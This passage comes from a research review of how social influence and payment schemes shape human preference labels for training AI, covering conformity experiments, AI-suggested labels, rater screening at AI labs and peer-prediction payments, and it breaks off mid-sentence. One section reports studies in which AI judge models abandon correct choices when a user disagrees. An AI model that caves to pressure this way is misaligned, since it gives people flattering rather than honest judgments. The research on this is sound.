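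The two sets of results may be less contradictory than they look. Germar's participants rated how acceptable and how morally required the utilitarian and deontological options each were. In groups, they rated both options as more acceptable and less required. Keshmirian and colleagues asked only about the utilitarian decision. If their groups had also become more tolerant of both options, their ratings would have risen in the same way, which would have looked like a move toward utilitarianism.

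A rater who has to choose between two answers can't record that both have become more acceptable to her. If discussion makes raters more tolerant in general, their choices could become closer to random, even though they have learned to see merit in both answers.

Some group members also have more influence than others. In *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates*, Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues (2019) had people discuss moral questions in groups of three. Groups that reached consensus often combined members who held extreme views with little confidence and one member who held a moderate view with high confidence. The confident moderates, whom the paper calls "confident grays", had the most influence on the group's answer. A calibration meeting might therefore produce a moderate standard because one rater was confident about it, even if most of the team started with different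 views.

Discussion can also change private opinions on subjects that people care about. Mallinson and Hatemi (2018), in *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change*, asked students at Penn State whether the university should have fired its football coach, Joe Paterno, after a child abuse scandal. Some students then spent 30 to 45 minutes in a group that unanimously opposed their view, while others only read opposing information. According to Franzen and Mader's summary, 38% of the discussion group changed their opinion, compared with 8% of the readers. The study had only 58 participants, but it asked for opinions privately before and after the discussion. Private answers are better evidence of changed views than spoken ones.

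### AI systems as peers and advisers

Bocian and colleagues ran a second experiment in virtual reality, with 138 British students. After judging the same 20 people privately, participants wore a headset and sat at a virtual table with three avatars, whose answers appeared on a whiteboard. Participants who were told that people controlled the avatars changed 30% of their answers, and those who were told that AI controlled them changed 26%. The difference was not statistically significant.

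Both figures are below the 43% for confederates in the same room, but the experiments took place in different countries. Bocian and colleagues think the result favors informational influence, because few people would worry whether an AI system accepts them. This is reasonable, but participants also knew that the experimenters would see their answers. Without a control group, it is also unclear how much of the 26% reflects ordinary changes of mind.

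Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, tested whether it matters if an AI system gives reasons. They assigned 165 people at random to a control group or one of three kinds of influence. Participants rated the decisions in 18 trolley-type dilemmas on a five-point scale. On 12 of these, the influence they encountered was meant to contradict the control group's typical answers:

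- In the human group, participants joined a video call with six confederates, who all gave the same answers without explanation.
- In the AI group, participants heard answers from what they thought was an autonomous AI system. In fact, an assistant played prerecorded messages in a robotic voice.
- In the AI reasoning group, the messages also gave one or two sentences of justification, such as an appeal to minimizing harm.

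The study measured conformity by each participant's average distance from a set of reference answers, where a smaller distance meant more conformity. The average distance was 1.12 in the human group, 1.23 in the AI reasoning group and 1.56 in the AI group. The AI system influenced people more when it gave reasons, and its influence was then indistinguishable from the human majority's.

That doesn't establish that the human majority and the AI system with reasons had equal influence. Given the statistical uncertainty, the majority's effect could have been clearly stronger or somewhat weaker. Venerina and colleagues also write, confusingly, that they derived the reference answers from the control group, but closeness to the control group's own answers would mean less conformity. They presumably mean the scripted answers they wrote to oppose the control group's. They also don't report how far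 the control group was from the reference answers, so it is unclear how much the AI system without reasons influenced anyone.

The comparison also favors the AI system, because the human confederates gave no reasons. A human majority that gave reasons might have had more influence than either AI system. As with the rational comments in the Duke experiment, part of the effect may have come from the arguments themselves.

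After answering aloud, each participant wrote an answer on an individual form. The two answers differed 56% of the time in the human group, but 2.6% of the time in the AI reasoning group and 0.8% in the AI group. Much of the agreement with the human majority was apparently compliance. One participant in the AI group suggested why people might respond differently to AI: "what is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me."

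Venerina and colleagues conclude that participants in the AI reasoning group truly updated their moral judgments. The written answers support this, but participants who had just answered aloud may have written the same thing to be consistent. The researchers don't make clear whether they calculated conformity from the spoken or the written answers. If they used the spoken ones, the AI system that gave reasons may have changed more private judgments than the human majority did, even though the two had similar effects on what people said.

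People may not notice this kind of influence. Venerina and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Krügel and colleagues in which people followed ChatGPT's moral advice but underestimated its effect on them. So a developer who shows raters AI suggestions can't rely on the raters to report whether the suggestions affected their labels. The prerecorded messages in Venerina and colleagues' experiment were much simpler than what current AI models can write. A model that responds to the details of a case or to the rater's objections could be more persuasive, but the experiment didn't test one.

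### Compliance or a changed view

To detect compliance, researchers must compare a public answer with a private one from the same person. To show that a person's private view changed, they need private answers before and after the influence. They also need a comparison without the influence, because some answers change anyway.

| Experiment | Private answer before | Private answer after | Comparison without the influence |
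|---|---|---|---|
| Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues (Zoom) | No | No | People who answered alone |
| Bocian and colleagues (confederates, avatars) | Yes | No | None |
| Keshmirian and colleagues (first experiment) | Yes | Yes | Dilemmas the group didn't discuss |
| Germar (group compromise) | Yes | Yes | None described |
| Mallinson and Hatemi (Paterno) | Yes | Yes | People who only read information |
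| Venerina and colleagues (AI and human majority) | No | Yes, right after each spoken answer | Separate control group |

Keshmirian and colleagues' first experiment and Mallinson and Hatemi's study have all three elements. Their results differ, but they also addressed different questions. Keshmirian and colleagues tested whether average ratings became more utilitarian, while Mallinson and Hatemi looked at whether individuals switched sides after facing unanimous opposition. Earlier research is also divided. Keshmirian's dissertation describes one experiment, by Cornwell and colleagues, in which private views generally followed public conformity, and another, by Rom and Conway, in which people changed their public answers to suit an observer but kept their private ones. Both compliance and real persuasion seem to occur, and their ratio probably varies across settings.

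The difference affects which labels a developer should worry about. If raters only go along with the group in calibration meetings, their answers there are unreliable, but the labels they give alone afterward should still reflect their own views. If the meetings change their views, their later labels change too, including those for items nobody discussed.

But a rater's label is less private than a participant's questionnaire, even when she works alone. Participants in these experiments had nothing to lose by returning to their own view once they were alone. A rater knows that her employer will see her label and may compare it with the team's agreed answer. She could keep giving the team's answer without believing it, and her labels before and after the meeting would look just like those of a rater who had changed her mind.

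## Experiments and audits on annotation data

The most direct evidence would come from an experiment that randomly varied what raters believed about each other's choices while they compared AI outputs. A search found no such experiment, but it may have missed one, and companies that collect preference data may have run tests they never published. The closest experiments either used other kinds of labeling work or varied something other than peer information, so each provides only part of the missing evidence.

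### Showing workers each other's answers

The closest experiment is in *Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing* (Eickhoff, 2018). Crowd workers judged whether documents were relevant to a search topic, a routine labeling task in search engine development. Next to each option, the screen showed how many of ten previous workers had supposedly chosen it. Eickhoff invented these counts and used them with 300 pairs of topics and documents.

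Workers chose "relevant" more often when they saw more votes for it, whether or not the document was relevant. High counts raised the share of "relevant" choices somewhat more than low counts reduced it, and counts of four to six had little effect. The earlier formula for a rater's choice gives roughly this pattern when λ is positive, because others have no influence when they seem evenly split.

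Eickhoff also measured how often workers agreed with the existing majority as votes accumulated. Agreement rose gradually when workers couldn't see the earlier votes, perhaps because a majority of many votes is more often right. It rose sharply when they could see them.

Another of Eickhoff's experiments suggests that when workers see such information affects their accuracy. Some workers first guessed a document's relevance from its age, its length and a random number, then saw the document and could change their answer. Their final labels were 67% correct, compared with 81% for workers who saw everything at once. Workers who saw the document first and the useless details afterward lost no accuracy. If a vote count has the same effect, a rater who sees it before reading the two answers may form an impression that reading them doesn't fully correct.

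These were real labeling tasks on an ordinary interface, unlike those in the moral psychology experiments. But professional assessors had already established which documents were relevant, and crowd workers agreed with them about 80% of the time without any help. Nobody can check a label on the nursing-exam question against an established answer. A rater might rely on her colleagues' judgments more on that question because it has no such answer, or less because she cares about it.

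Duan, Ho and Yin (2020), in *Does Exposure to Diverse Perspectives Mitigate Biases in Crowdwork?*, paired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Paired workers first answered alone, then saw their partner's answer, discussed the item by text for up to two minutes, and gave a final answer. A correct final answer earned a 20-cent bonus. In an image-sorting task with 392 workers, paired workers were somewhat more accurate than those who worked alone. In a second task, 331 workers classified political statements as factual claims or opinions. Discussion made no detectable difference to accuracy, even when liberals and conservatives talked to each other.

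That second result doesn't show that workers ignored their partners, because changes for better and for worse could have canceled out. Duan and colleagues report accuracy but not how often workers adopted their partner's answer, which would help to estimate λ. The discussions were also short, averaging about three messages per item.

### Suggested labels

Some labeling projects have an AI model suggest labels and ask people to review them. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested how much the suggestions change the final labels, using 410 workers and more than 7,000 annotations. Workers read excerpts from community conversations, most of them about COVID-19 vaccination in New York, and chose the themes that applied, such as mistrust or the influence of family and friends. Five people labeled each excerpt.

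A control group saw no suggestions. Other groups saw labels from the AI model GPT-4 as a list of "suggested tags", as the same list with a note that it came from AI, or as highlighted options on the answer form. Another group saw a list from a different model, Llama 3.1. The table shows what share of the model's labels the workers also chose, depending on how many of the five workers had to agree. The control group's labels are compared with GPT-4's.

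| Workers who had to agree | No suggestions | GPT-4 suggestions | Llama suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% | 65% |
| 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% | 53% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% | 30% |

Under majority rule, about half of the apparent agreement between the workers and GPT-4 arose because the workers had seen GPT-4's answers. The suggestions also changed the overall picture of what people in New York had said. Workers found four excerpts in which someone based a vaccination decision on data when they had no suggestions, and 19 when they had GPT-4's list.

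A developer who tested GPT-4 against the assisted labels would also overrate it. Its average F1 score, which measures accuracy from 0 to 1, was 0.47 against labels from unassisted workers and 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its list.

These effects are large, but it is unclear how much of them is social. Telling workers that the suggestions came from AI seems to have made little difference, since the three presentations differed by only six percentage points under majority rule. Workers may have treated the suggestions as evidence, or they may have started from the answer they were shown and seen no reason to change it. Saving time is a less obvious explanation, because workers with GPT-4's suggestions spent 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt, compared with 54 seconds in the control group. However, part of that difference came from an extra question about whether the suggestions were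 helpful.

The task also made it easy for suggestions to influence workers. Schroeder and colleagues deliberately chose an ambiguous task, and most workers probably had no prior opinion on whether an excerpt was about "resilience, connection and hope". A rater deciding whether someone should report a friend may start with a firmer opinion.

People may also accept a suggestion because rejecting it is more work. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people review AI-suggested figures for greenhouse gas emissions, taken from tables in company reports. Participants accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to supply the correct figure after flagging an error. A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. Participants who viewed AI favorably missed more errors than skeptics did, and attitudes toward AI predicted performance better than any demographic characteristic.

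Something similar could happen with peer information. If a platform asks raters for a written justification only when they disagree with the team's usual answer, some will probably agree just to avoid writing one. Their labels would then follow their colleagues' choices even though they neither trust their colleagues nor want to please them. More instructions to think independently would do little to change this.

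### A second look at moral ratings

The evidence on suggestions comes from tasks that have little to do with morality, but *MM-SCALE* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of moral judgments collected through a process that involved an AI model. The dataset pairs images with 21,977 short descriptions of actions, such as accepting an opened bottle of water from a stranger on a hot day. Paid workers in the United States and Britain rated how morally acceptable each action was on a scale from 1 to 5, with three workers per action.

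An AI model rated the same actions as the workers. When its rating differed from a worker's by at least one point, the interface asked the worker to confirm their rating. This happened for 5,284 actions (24.0% of the total). Workers changed their rating in 366 of those cases (6.9% of them, and 1.7% of all actions).

The 6.9% is far smaller than the shifts Schroeder and colleagues found. One likely reason is that these workers had already committed to an answer and were asked to confirm it rather than offered a ready-made alternative. The figure is close to the 8.9% of responses that changed verdict in the Reddit experiment after people saw how others had voted, though 3.2% in that experiment changed just because the researchers asked twice. Park and colleagues had no randomly chosen comparison group that took a second look, so some of the 366 changes probably had nothing to do with the model.

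Even so, choosing items for review in this way can bias a dataset toward the model. Suppose a worker sometimes clicks the wrong number. She gets a chance to correct the mistake if her rating then differs from the model's, but not if it matches. Even if workers corrected only real mistakes and ignored the model's ratings, the final ratings would agree with the model more than they should. A company that sends labels back for review whenever a rater disagrees with her colleagues would create the same kind of bias toward the majority.

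Park and colleagues checked whether the second looks mattered by removing all the reconfirmed examples, which changed their overall ranking score by less than 0.01. This is only weak evidence that the effect was small, because every model they tested scored between 0.93 and 0.95 on that measure, and they argue that it hides important differences. Better evidence is that so few ratings changed.

### Instructions and displayed numbers

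Companies also shape labels on purpose, through training and the wording of questions. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a simple game in which a vehicle makes deliveries on a grid. The vehicle loses a point for each move and gains one for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination. Participants learned these rules, watched pairs of short paths and chose one path from each pair.

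Because everyone had learned the same scoring system, the researchers could study how people turn values into choices. One participant might prefer the path that earned more points in the clip, while another might prefer a path that earned fewer points but headed sensibly toward the destination. A preference model is a developer's assumption about which criterion people are using. If the assumption is wrong, the developer will misread the choices and learn the wrong rewards.

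In one experiment, with about 40 people per group, the screen showed either the points each path earned or a measure of how far its decisions fell short of the best ones. Participants' choices moved toward whichever number they saw, although nobody had told them to use it. Teaching people to calculate one of the numbers, with ten people per group, also moved their choices toward it. When participants learned the method in one game and then judged paths in another, the training still moved them toward counting points, but not toward judging the quality of decisions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating decision quality, which is harder, tired people out.

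Changing only the question had weaker effects. Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes", instead of which one people preferred, moved choices slightly but significantly toward the points total. Asking which path reflected "better decision-making" had no significant effect. In a version of the game with random teleportation, a question that the researchers wrote to encourage one way of choosing significantly encouraged a different one. These groups each had only nine or ten people, so the effect sizes are very uncertain.

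The displayed numbers are the part most relevant to peer information. A vote count next to an answer might also affect raters who are not told to use it. But a vote count is a fact about other people, whereas the numbers in the game were accurate facts about the paths, and participants had good reason to consider them.

A company could tell raters to give their own view and disregard what colleagues might say. This might work, since the game shows that a question's wording can change labels while people's values stay the same. But the game also shows that a reasonable-sounding question can have an effect its author didn't expect. These experiments don't establish whether such an instruction would reduce λ.

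Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite studies by Treiman and colleagues, in which people changed their answers when they believed the answers would train an AI system. Some overrode their own judgment to teach the system norms they thought it should have. A rater might do this with the nursing exam, choosing the answer she thinks a chatbot should give the public over the one she would give a friend.

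### Whether raters would notice

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that raters can report whether their colleagues influenced them. Fifty people recruited through Prolific each compared 20 pairs of AI answers from a public dataset that Anthropic had collected for training chatbots. For half of the comparisons, a new page then displayed the answer they had chosen and asked them to explain why it was better. Four of these pages instead presented the rejected answer as their choice.

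Participants pointed out the switch in only 18 of 200 cases (9%), and 39 of the 50 participants didn't object to any of their four switches. Psychologists call this choice blindness, and earlier researchers had found it with photographs of faces and with political and moral opinions.

The written explanations suggest that 91% overstates how many participants were fooled. In 42 cases, participants praised something that appeared only in the switched answer. One chose an accurate explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then defended a confused answer that described Lucifer as a planet. But in 69 cases, participants described the answer they originally chose, so they may have written from memory without reading the page closely. Another 71 explanations were too vague to match to either answer. Some participants may also have noticed a problem and said nothing, and 40% showed some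 sign of awareness during the task or in a questionnaire afterward.

Switches were hard to spot because the page showed only one answer and didn't say whether it was A or B. Wu notes that professional platforms often keep both answers on the screen. People may also remember moral choices better than choices between two explanations of a name. In an earlier experiment that Wu cites, participants noticed between a third and a half of the changes to their answers on moral questions.

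This experiment undermines the value of asking raters for their reasons, though it doesn't show that anything influenced the choice itself, since the switch came afterward. Someone who can fluently explain a choice she never made could also explain a choice that her colleagues had influenced, without mentioning them or being aware of their influence. In the Reddit experiment, some participants wrote that other people's opinions didn't sway them. These statements may be poor evidence about λ even if they are sincere.

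### AI judges under social pressure

If human raters are open to influence, a developer could use AI models to compare the answers instead. Wu gave 200 pairs from the same dataset to 15 models from eight developers. Each model chose an answer, explained its choice, and then received one of three follow-up messages. One calmly but falsely stated that the model had preferred the answer it had rejected. Another correctly stated its choice, but added that the user thought the other answer was much better and that the model should reconsider. The third correctly stated its choice and applied no pressure.

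The models could evidently identify their own choices, but they usually abandoned them when a user disagreed. When the user misstated a model's choice, nine of the 15 models went along with the mistake at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six did so between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time. When the user disagreed with the choice, the median model gave in 91.4% of the time, across the 13 models that received the correct version of the message.

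For some models, detecting the mistake depended on having their own explanation in the conversation. When Wu asked for a choice without reasons, four models became significantly more likely to accept the wrong attribution, with DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rising from 1.5% to 51.7%.

The pressure in this test came from one user, but other researchers have studied pressure from groups. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) describes an earlier benchmark, BenchForm, in which models conformed more to larger majorities and in longer interactions. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) reports that models, like people, conform more when they expect a later evaluation or a continuing relationship with the group. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) reports that models give more weight to human experts' judgments than to other models'.

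There is some disagreement about what to call this behavior. Normative influence on people involves a wish for approval, and *Who Do LLMs Trust?* argues that models don't feel approval or embarrassment as people do. On that view, apparent conformity must come from learned habits, instruction following or an estimate of who is reliable. The difference matters less in practice for AI judges than for human raters, because a developer can prevent all of these effects by leaving other people's opinions out of the prompt, while human raters already have beliefs about their colleagues when they start work.

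This makes AI judges easier to isolate, but a model that learned from human preference labels would also have learned whatever effect peer beliefs had on those labels. If a developer has several AI judges discuss each case, the results on groups suggest that their votes won't be independent. The exact rates may not apply to the best models of late 2026, since Wu tested much weaker ones, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

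### Four kinds of answer

A company could also look for unreliable labels in its existing data by checking whether raters give the same answer to the same question. Ghafouri and colleagues propose several such checks, including showing a rater the same item again later, rewording it, or reordering the options. They use the results to sort answers into four types, shown here with their examples from PRISM, a public dataset in which people scored chatbot responses from 1 to 100.

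| Type of answer | What it means | Example: scores from one rater | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference but has to answer | 10, 50 and 100 for the same reply to "Hello" | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a preference on the spot from whatever stands out | 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
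| Measurement artifact | The task, or a misreading of it, produced the answer | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the user's message | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference | The answer reflects the rater's values or tastes, even if they are not fully settled | 63 and 85 for a reply agreeing that someone who leads an insurrection can't be a good person | Use it for training |

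When two raters disagree because they have different values, a developer might want to represent both, but there is nothing to represent when they disagree because neither has a view.

Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM where a rater gave identical responses scores that differed by at least 15 points. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine preference. They classified only these inconsistent ratings, so the proportions don't describe the whole dataset.

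They also analyzed PluriHarms, in which 100 raters scored how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. On three pairs of prompts with the same meaning but different wording, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to an equivalent request in different technical language.

Inconsistent raters were also more lenient. The more consistent half gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, which is why removing the most inconsistent raters flipped 18.6% of the majority verdicts. If inconsistency were just random noise, removing those raters would probably not push the verdicts in one direction.

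The new verdicts aren't necessarily better. A rater who scores nearly every prompt close to 100 will look very consistent because her scores barely vary. Raters like this could account for some of the link between consistency and severity. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering raters this way would improve a reward model.

### Why consistent answers can still depend on others

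Consistency checks also can't detect a misinterpretation that a rater applies consistently, as Ghafouri and colleagues themselves point out. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every check, even if the company meant something else.

The same is true of a rater with a stable belief about her colleagues. If the rater in the nursing-exam example always expects them to favor caution, that expectation will push her toward A by the same amount each time she sees the question. Rewording the question or swapping the order of the answers won't remove this effect, because neither changes her belief about them. Her socially contingent judgment could therefore look like a genuine preference.

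A consistency filter can even favor such raters, because a rater's belief about what her colleagues choose can make her look more reliable. Suppose a rater would choose A 55% of the time if she thought her colleagues were evenly split, and that her choices vary at random from one occasion to the next. She would give the same answer twice about 50% of the time. If she instead believes that 80% of her colleagues choose A, and her λ is 0.5, she chooses A 71% of the time and repeats her answer about 59% of the time.

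Suppose a colleague has a firmer view on the other side. If he ignored everyone else, he would choose B 71% of the time and repeat his answer about 59% of the time. If he instead has the same λ and also believes that 80% of the others choose A, his preference for B and his tendency to follow the majority nearly cancel out. He then chooses B only 55% of the time and repeats his answer about 50% of the time. A company that kept only the more consistent rater would keep the first, who barely has a preference, and drop the colleague, because his stronger preference goes against what both believe the majority chose.

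Asking a rater the same question twice could pick up this influence if her beliefs about her colleagues changed in between, for instance after a calibration meeting. But the company would see only that her answers differed, and might conclude that she had no real opinion. To identify the cause, it would need to know what she believed about her colleagues each time.

Agreement between raters is no better as a test. In Schroeder and colleagues' study, when all five workers saw the same suggestions, they agreed unanimously on far more of the suggested labels. Quality would have appeared to improve if it had been measured by agreement. A shared belief about what other raters choose could raise agreement in the same way, even if no rater had seen another's vote.

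## How raters come to know or guess what others choose

Raters who never see each other's votes can still form beliefs about how the others vote. The rater in the nursing-exam example may have based her suspicion on the company's guidelines, a test she took when she applied, or a remark in a chat channel. The table lists six ways preference work can shape raters' beliefs about each other, and what a search of public sources found about each one.

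| Route | What a rater can learn | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| Screening by agreement | Colleagues who kept the job tend to answer like the researchers, or like each other | OpenAI described its criteria in 2020 and 2022 |
| Test questions with fixed answers | What the company wants, and so what trained colleagues probably choose | OpenAI described their use in training in 2020; little on current use |
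| Feedback on disagreement | What a colleague chose on a particular item | OpenAI described it in 2020; nothing on current use |
| Shared guidelines and chat channels | The standard colleagues are supposed to apply, and sometimes their opinions on hard cases | Accounts from 2019 to 2026, but not the conversations themselves |
| Adjudication meetings, where raters settle a disputed label | Colleagues' answers, their reasons and the final verdict | OpenAI described office hours and video calls in 2020; nothing on raters settling labels together |
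| Payment for matching | Nothing directly, but she has a reason to guess | Nothing on leading labs' preference data |

### OpenAI's early projects

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) is probably still the most detailed public account of how a lab managed its raters. For this paper, OpenAI had people compare summaries of Reddit posts. New raters first did paid training on a shared set of summaries. On some comparisons, OpenAI immediately told them which summary the researchers had chosen and why. It kept the raters who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough.

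Most comparisons went to a single rater, but 10% to 20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool, which let the researchers measure how often raters agreed and show them the cases on which they had disagreed. Raters discussed difficult comparisons with each other in a chat room and could talk through disagreements with the researchers on video calls. OpenAI fired the lowest-performing raters.

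Raters learned what the researchers preferred from the training feedback, and could learn what their colleagues thought from the disagreement feedback and the chat room. If raters couldn't tell which questions came from the shared pool, anyone worried about her agreement rate had a reason to consider her colleagues' likely answers on every question.

There is no sign that the raters developed a standard of their own. They agreed with each other 72% of the time, about as often as they agreed with the researchers (73%) and the researchers agreed with each other (73%). If the raters had mainly copied each other, they would probably have agreed with each other more than with the researchers. Discussion may have had a large effect on the researchers, who agreed on about 95% of the comparisons they had discussed and on 65% to 80% of the rest, depending on difficulty. But the discussed comparisons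 may have been unusual in other ways, and the higher agreement doesn't show that the researchers' judgments were more often right.

OpenAI also found that leaving out the labels of raters with low agreement rates didn't make its reward model more accurate. Screening raters this way might work even less well for moral labels, because a good answer to a moral question is harder to define than a good summary.

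Written examples can have a similar effect to feedback. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), OpenAI's researchers gave the data company Scale AI written instructions and about 100 of their own comparisons. Raters who know that their colleagues learned from the same examples can make a good guess at what those colleagues will choose.

### Two approaches in 2022

OpenAI's InstructGPT project and Anthropic's early work on a helpful and harmless assistant selected raters very differently. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), applicants to OpenAI ranked model outputs and flagged sensitive text. The researchers compared the results with their own labels and applied the 75% cutoff mentioned earlier to both tasks. They also scored applicants' written responses to sensitive prompts and asked applicants for which topics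 and cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech.

OpenAI therefore selected raters for agreeing with its researchers, not with each other. Later accounts sometimes confuse the two. For example, *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) states that OpenAI chose raters who agreed with each other. The distinction matters because an applicant who wants to pass OpenAI's test has to guess what the researchers think, and other applicants' opinions help only if they indicate what the researchers think.

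The screening doesn't seem to have made OpenAI's raters more alike. They agreed 72.6% of the time, while a separate group that OpenAI hired without the screening test agreed 77.3%. The groups may not have compared the same outputs, so this is weak evidence. It is even weaker evidence about moral judgments, because only 1.1% of the prompts in the reward model's training data asked for one.

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's researchers reviewed the writing of roughly 20 of the most prolific workers, who accounted for about 80% of the data, and "did not filter workers based on agreement". They assumed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the AI model would also judge its answers well. When the researchers later checked, workers agreed with them only about 63% of the time.

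Anthropic's workers also wrote their own messages to the model and chose between two replies at each turn, so a worker usually had no colleague's judgment of the same pair to learn or match. She could still have a general idea of what others preferred.

Anthropic invited its selected workers to a Slack channel. Coyne describes the channel as a place to discuss hard cases, but Anthropic mentions only using it to check that pay was fair and to let workers report problems. Those problems might have included hard cases, but this is weak evidence that workers learned each other's opinions there.

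The two companies used different tasks, and Anthropic let workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Either difference could lower agreement, so Anthropic's lower agreement rate doesn't show that its workers were less influenced by peers.

### Recent accounts

More recent evidence comes mainly from leaks, journalists and unions. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) uses internal OpenAI material to describe the work of hundreds of contractors. They choose tasks from a dashboard, read a real ChatGPT conversation, summarize what the user wants, and then rate and critique several responses. They have instruction guides and Slack channels. One guide asks for writing that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm", and internal documents show contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic. A contractor who reads such guidance can reasonably expect colleagues to mark down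 flattery, even if she has never spoken to them. Anthropic told Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

Google uses raters employed by the contractor GlobalLogic, among others. Ten of them told the Guardian in 2025 that they worked in "siloes", as quoted in Slashdot's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions*. One rater said raters typically received as little information as possible, or that their guidelines changed too quickly to enforce consistently, according to Slashdot's *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart*.

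GlobalLogic's raters had internal social channels. Fortune (2025) reported a task lead's complaint that management had deleted posts about working conditions from these channels and held a meeting to discourage more. If so, a company may limit contact between raters for reasons unrelated to keeping their labels independent. Raters with less contact may still think about their colleagues' choices, but they have less information to base their guesses on.

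Working conditions may also encourage raters to rely on those guesses. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* draws on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and interviews with 15. Of those surveyed, 87% said they regularly received tasks they lacked adequate training for. Among workers whose tasks came with an estimated completion time, more than half felt it was often too short. The report also lists unclear evaluation metrics and loss of access to work as problems. A rater who is rushed, poorly trained and unsure how the company will evaluate her has good reason to choose the answer she thinks is expected. However, the respondents did many kinds of data work, and a survey by a union and an advocacy group may have attracted workers with complaints.

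It is unclear how often companies screen raters by their agreement with colleagues. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) calls agreement with other raters and agreement with experts the two standard criteria, but it surveys research papers, so it can't establish what companies do now. A search found no public document from 2025 or 2026 in which a leading lab states whether its raters see each other's choices, what it tells them when they disagree, or whether agreement affects their pay or access to work.

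Outside researchers can't easily tell from the data which raters worked together or received the same feedback. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, the available datasets don't reliably identify individual raters and often lack records of how the company distributed tasks.

### When it pays to match

Output agreement, which pays raters for matching each other, gives a rater a direct reason to care what others chose. Suppose she favors A but thinks that only 30% of her colleagues chose it and the rest chose B, and the company pays her 20 cents if she matches a randomly selected colleague. She would expect to earn 14 cents on average by reporting B, but only 6 cents by reporting A, the option she prefers.

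Under this rule, a rater who cares only about the money always reports the answer she thinks more than half of her colleagues chose. In the earlier formula, her susceptibility (λ) would be infinite. Real raters may also care about honesty, and because an honest report costs them only 8 cents here, many would probably still report A.

Raters have more at stake if agreement decides who keeps the job. Suppose a platform drops raters who match a random colleague on fewer than 75% of 20 shared items. On 16 easy items, a rater's honest answer has an 80% chance of matching. On the other four, which are contested, she holds a minority view with a 30% chance of matching. She can expect 14 matches (70%) if she answers honestly, but 15.6 (78%) if she switches to the majority answer on those four. The platform would then get her real opinion only on the easy items, where it is least useful.

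Output agreement began as a cheap way to label images. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, describes a 2004 computer game by von Ahn and Dabbish in which two players saw the same image and earned a reward if their descriptions matched. Lehmann points out that a player who recognizes an Iberian lynx should say "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species. Such games are therefore "disguised guessing games", in which the best strategy is to guess the majority opinion.

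Output agreement does reward honest answers if people believe that others are most likely to see what they see. *Peer Truth Serum* (Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic, 2017) calls such beliefs self-dominating, and gives the example of people counting the customers in the same restaurant at the same time. But someone who dislikes a product with an excellent reputation may think she received a bad sample, and still expect most customers to be satisfied. The rater in the nursing-exam example is in the same position. Output agreement therefore tends to discourage honest answers from raters who know they are in the minority. Other raters in the minority may wrongly assume that most people share their view, and they would answer honestly.

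### The Krupka-Weber method

Economists use this payment on purpose to measure second-order beliefs. In the Krupka-Weber method, participants rate how socially appropriate an action is and earn a bonus if their rating matches the most common one. Apffelstaedt and colleagues used the same kind of bonus in their experiment on voting and selfishness.

*Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026) used the method in two experiments with 2,658 participants in Britain and the United States. In the first, British participants rated 11 ways of splitting £10 between two people. Some read that a person had chosen the split, and others that an AI model had chosen it on a person's behalf. Everyone received £0.75, plus £0.50 if they matched the most common rating on a randomly selected split. Participants rated the AI model's offers as less appropriate,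 although the most common response stayed the same. This is evidence that people think others judge AI models more harshly, but not necessarily that they do so themselves.

Rewarding raters for matching the most common answer gives them an even stronger incentive to conform than rewarding them for matching one random colleague. A rater who thinks that 30% of a large pool chose A would expect a 30% chance of matching a random member by reporting A, but almost no chance of matching the majority. If a company paid for preference labels this way, its dataset would mostly record what raters believed about each other (q) instead of their private leanings (u).

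### Payments that favor honest minorities

Theorists have designed payments that compare a rater's answer with those of others but make it worthwhile to report a minority opinion. These payments rely on the fact that a person's own opinion is evidence about what other people think.

Peer prediction, which Miller and colleagues proposed in 2005, treats each answer as a forecast. Suppose everyone initially expects 25% of raters to favor A. A rater who favors A takes this as a sign that A is more popular than she expected and raises her estimate to 40%, while one who favors B lowers it to 20%. The company turns a report of A into a 40% forecast that a random colleague will choose A, and a report of B into a 20% forecast. It then pays the rater according to the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the colleague's actual answer.

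If colleagues are honest, a rater who favors A can expect these scores:

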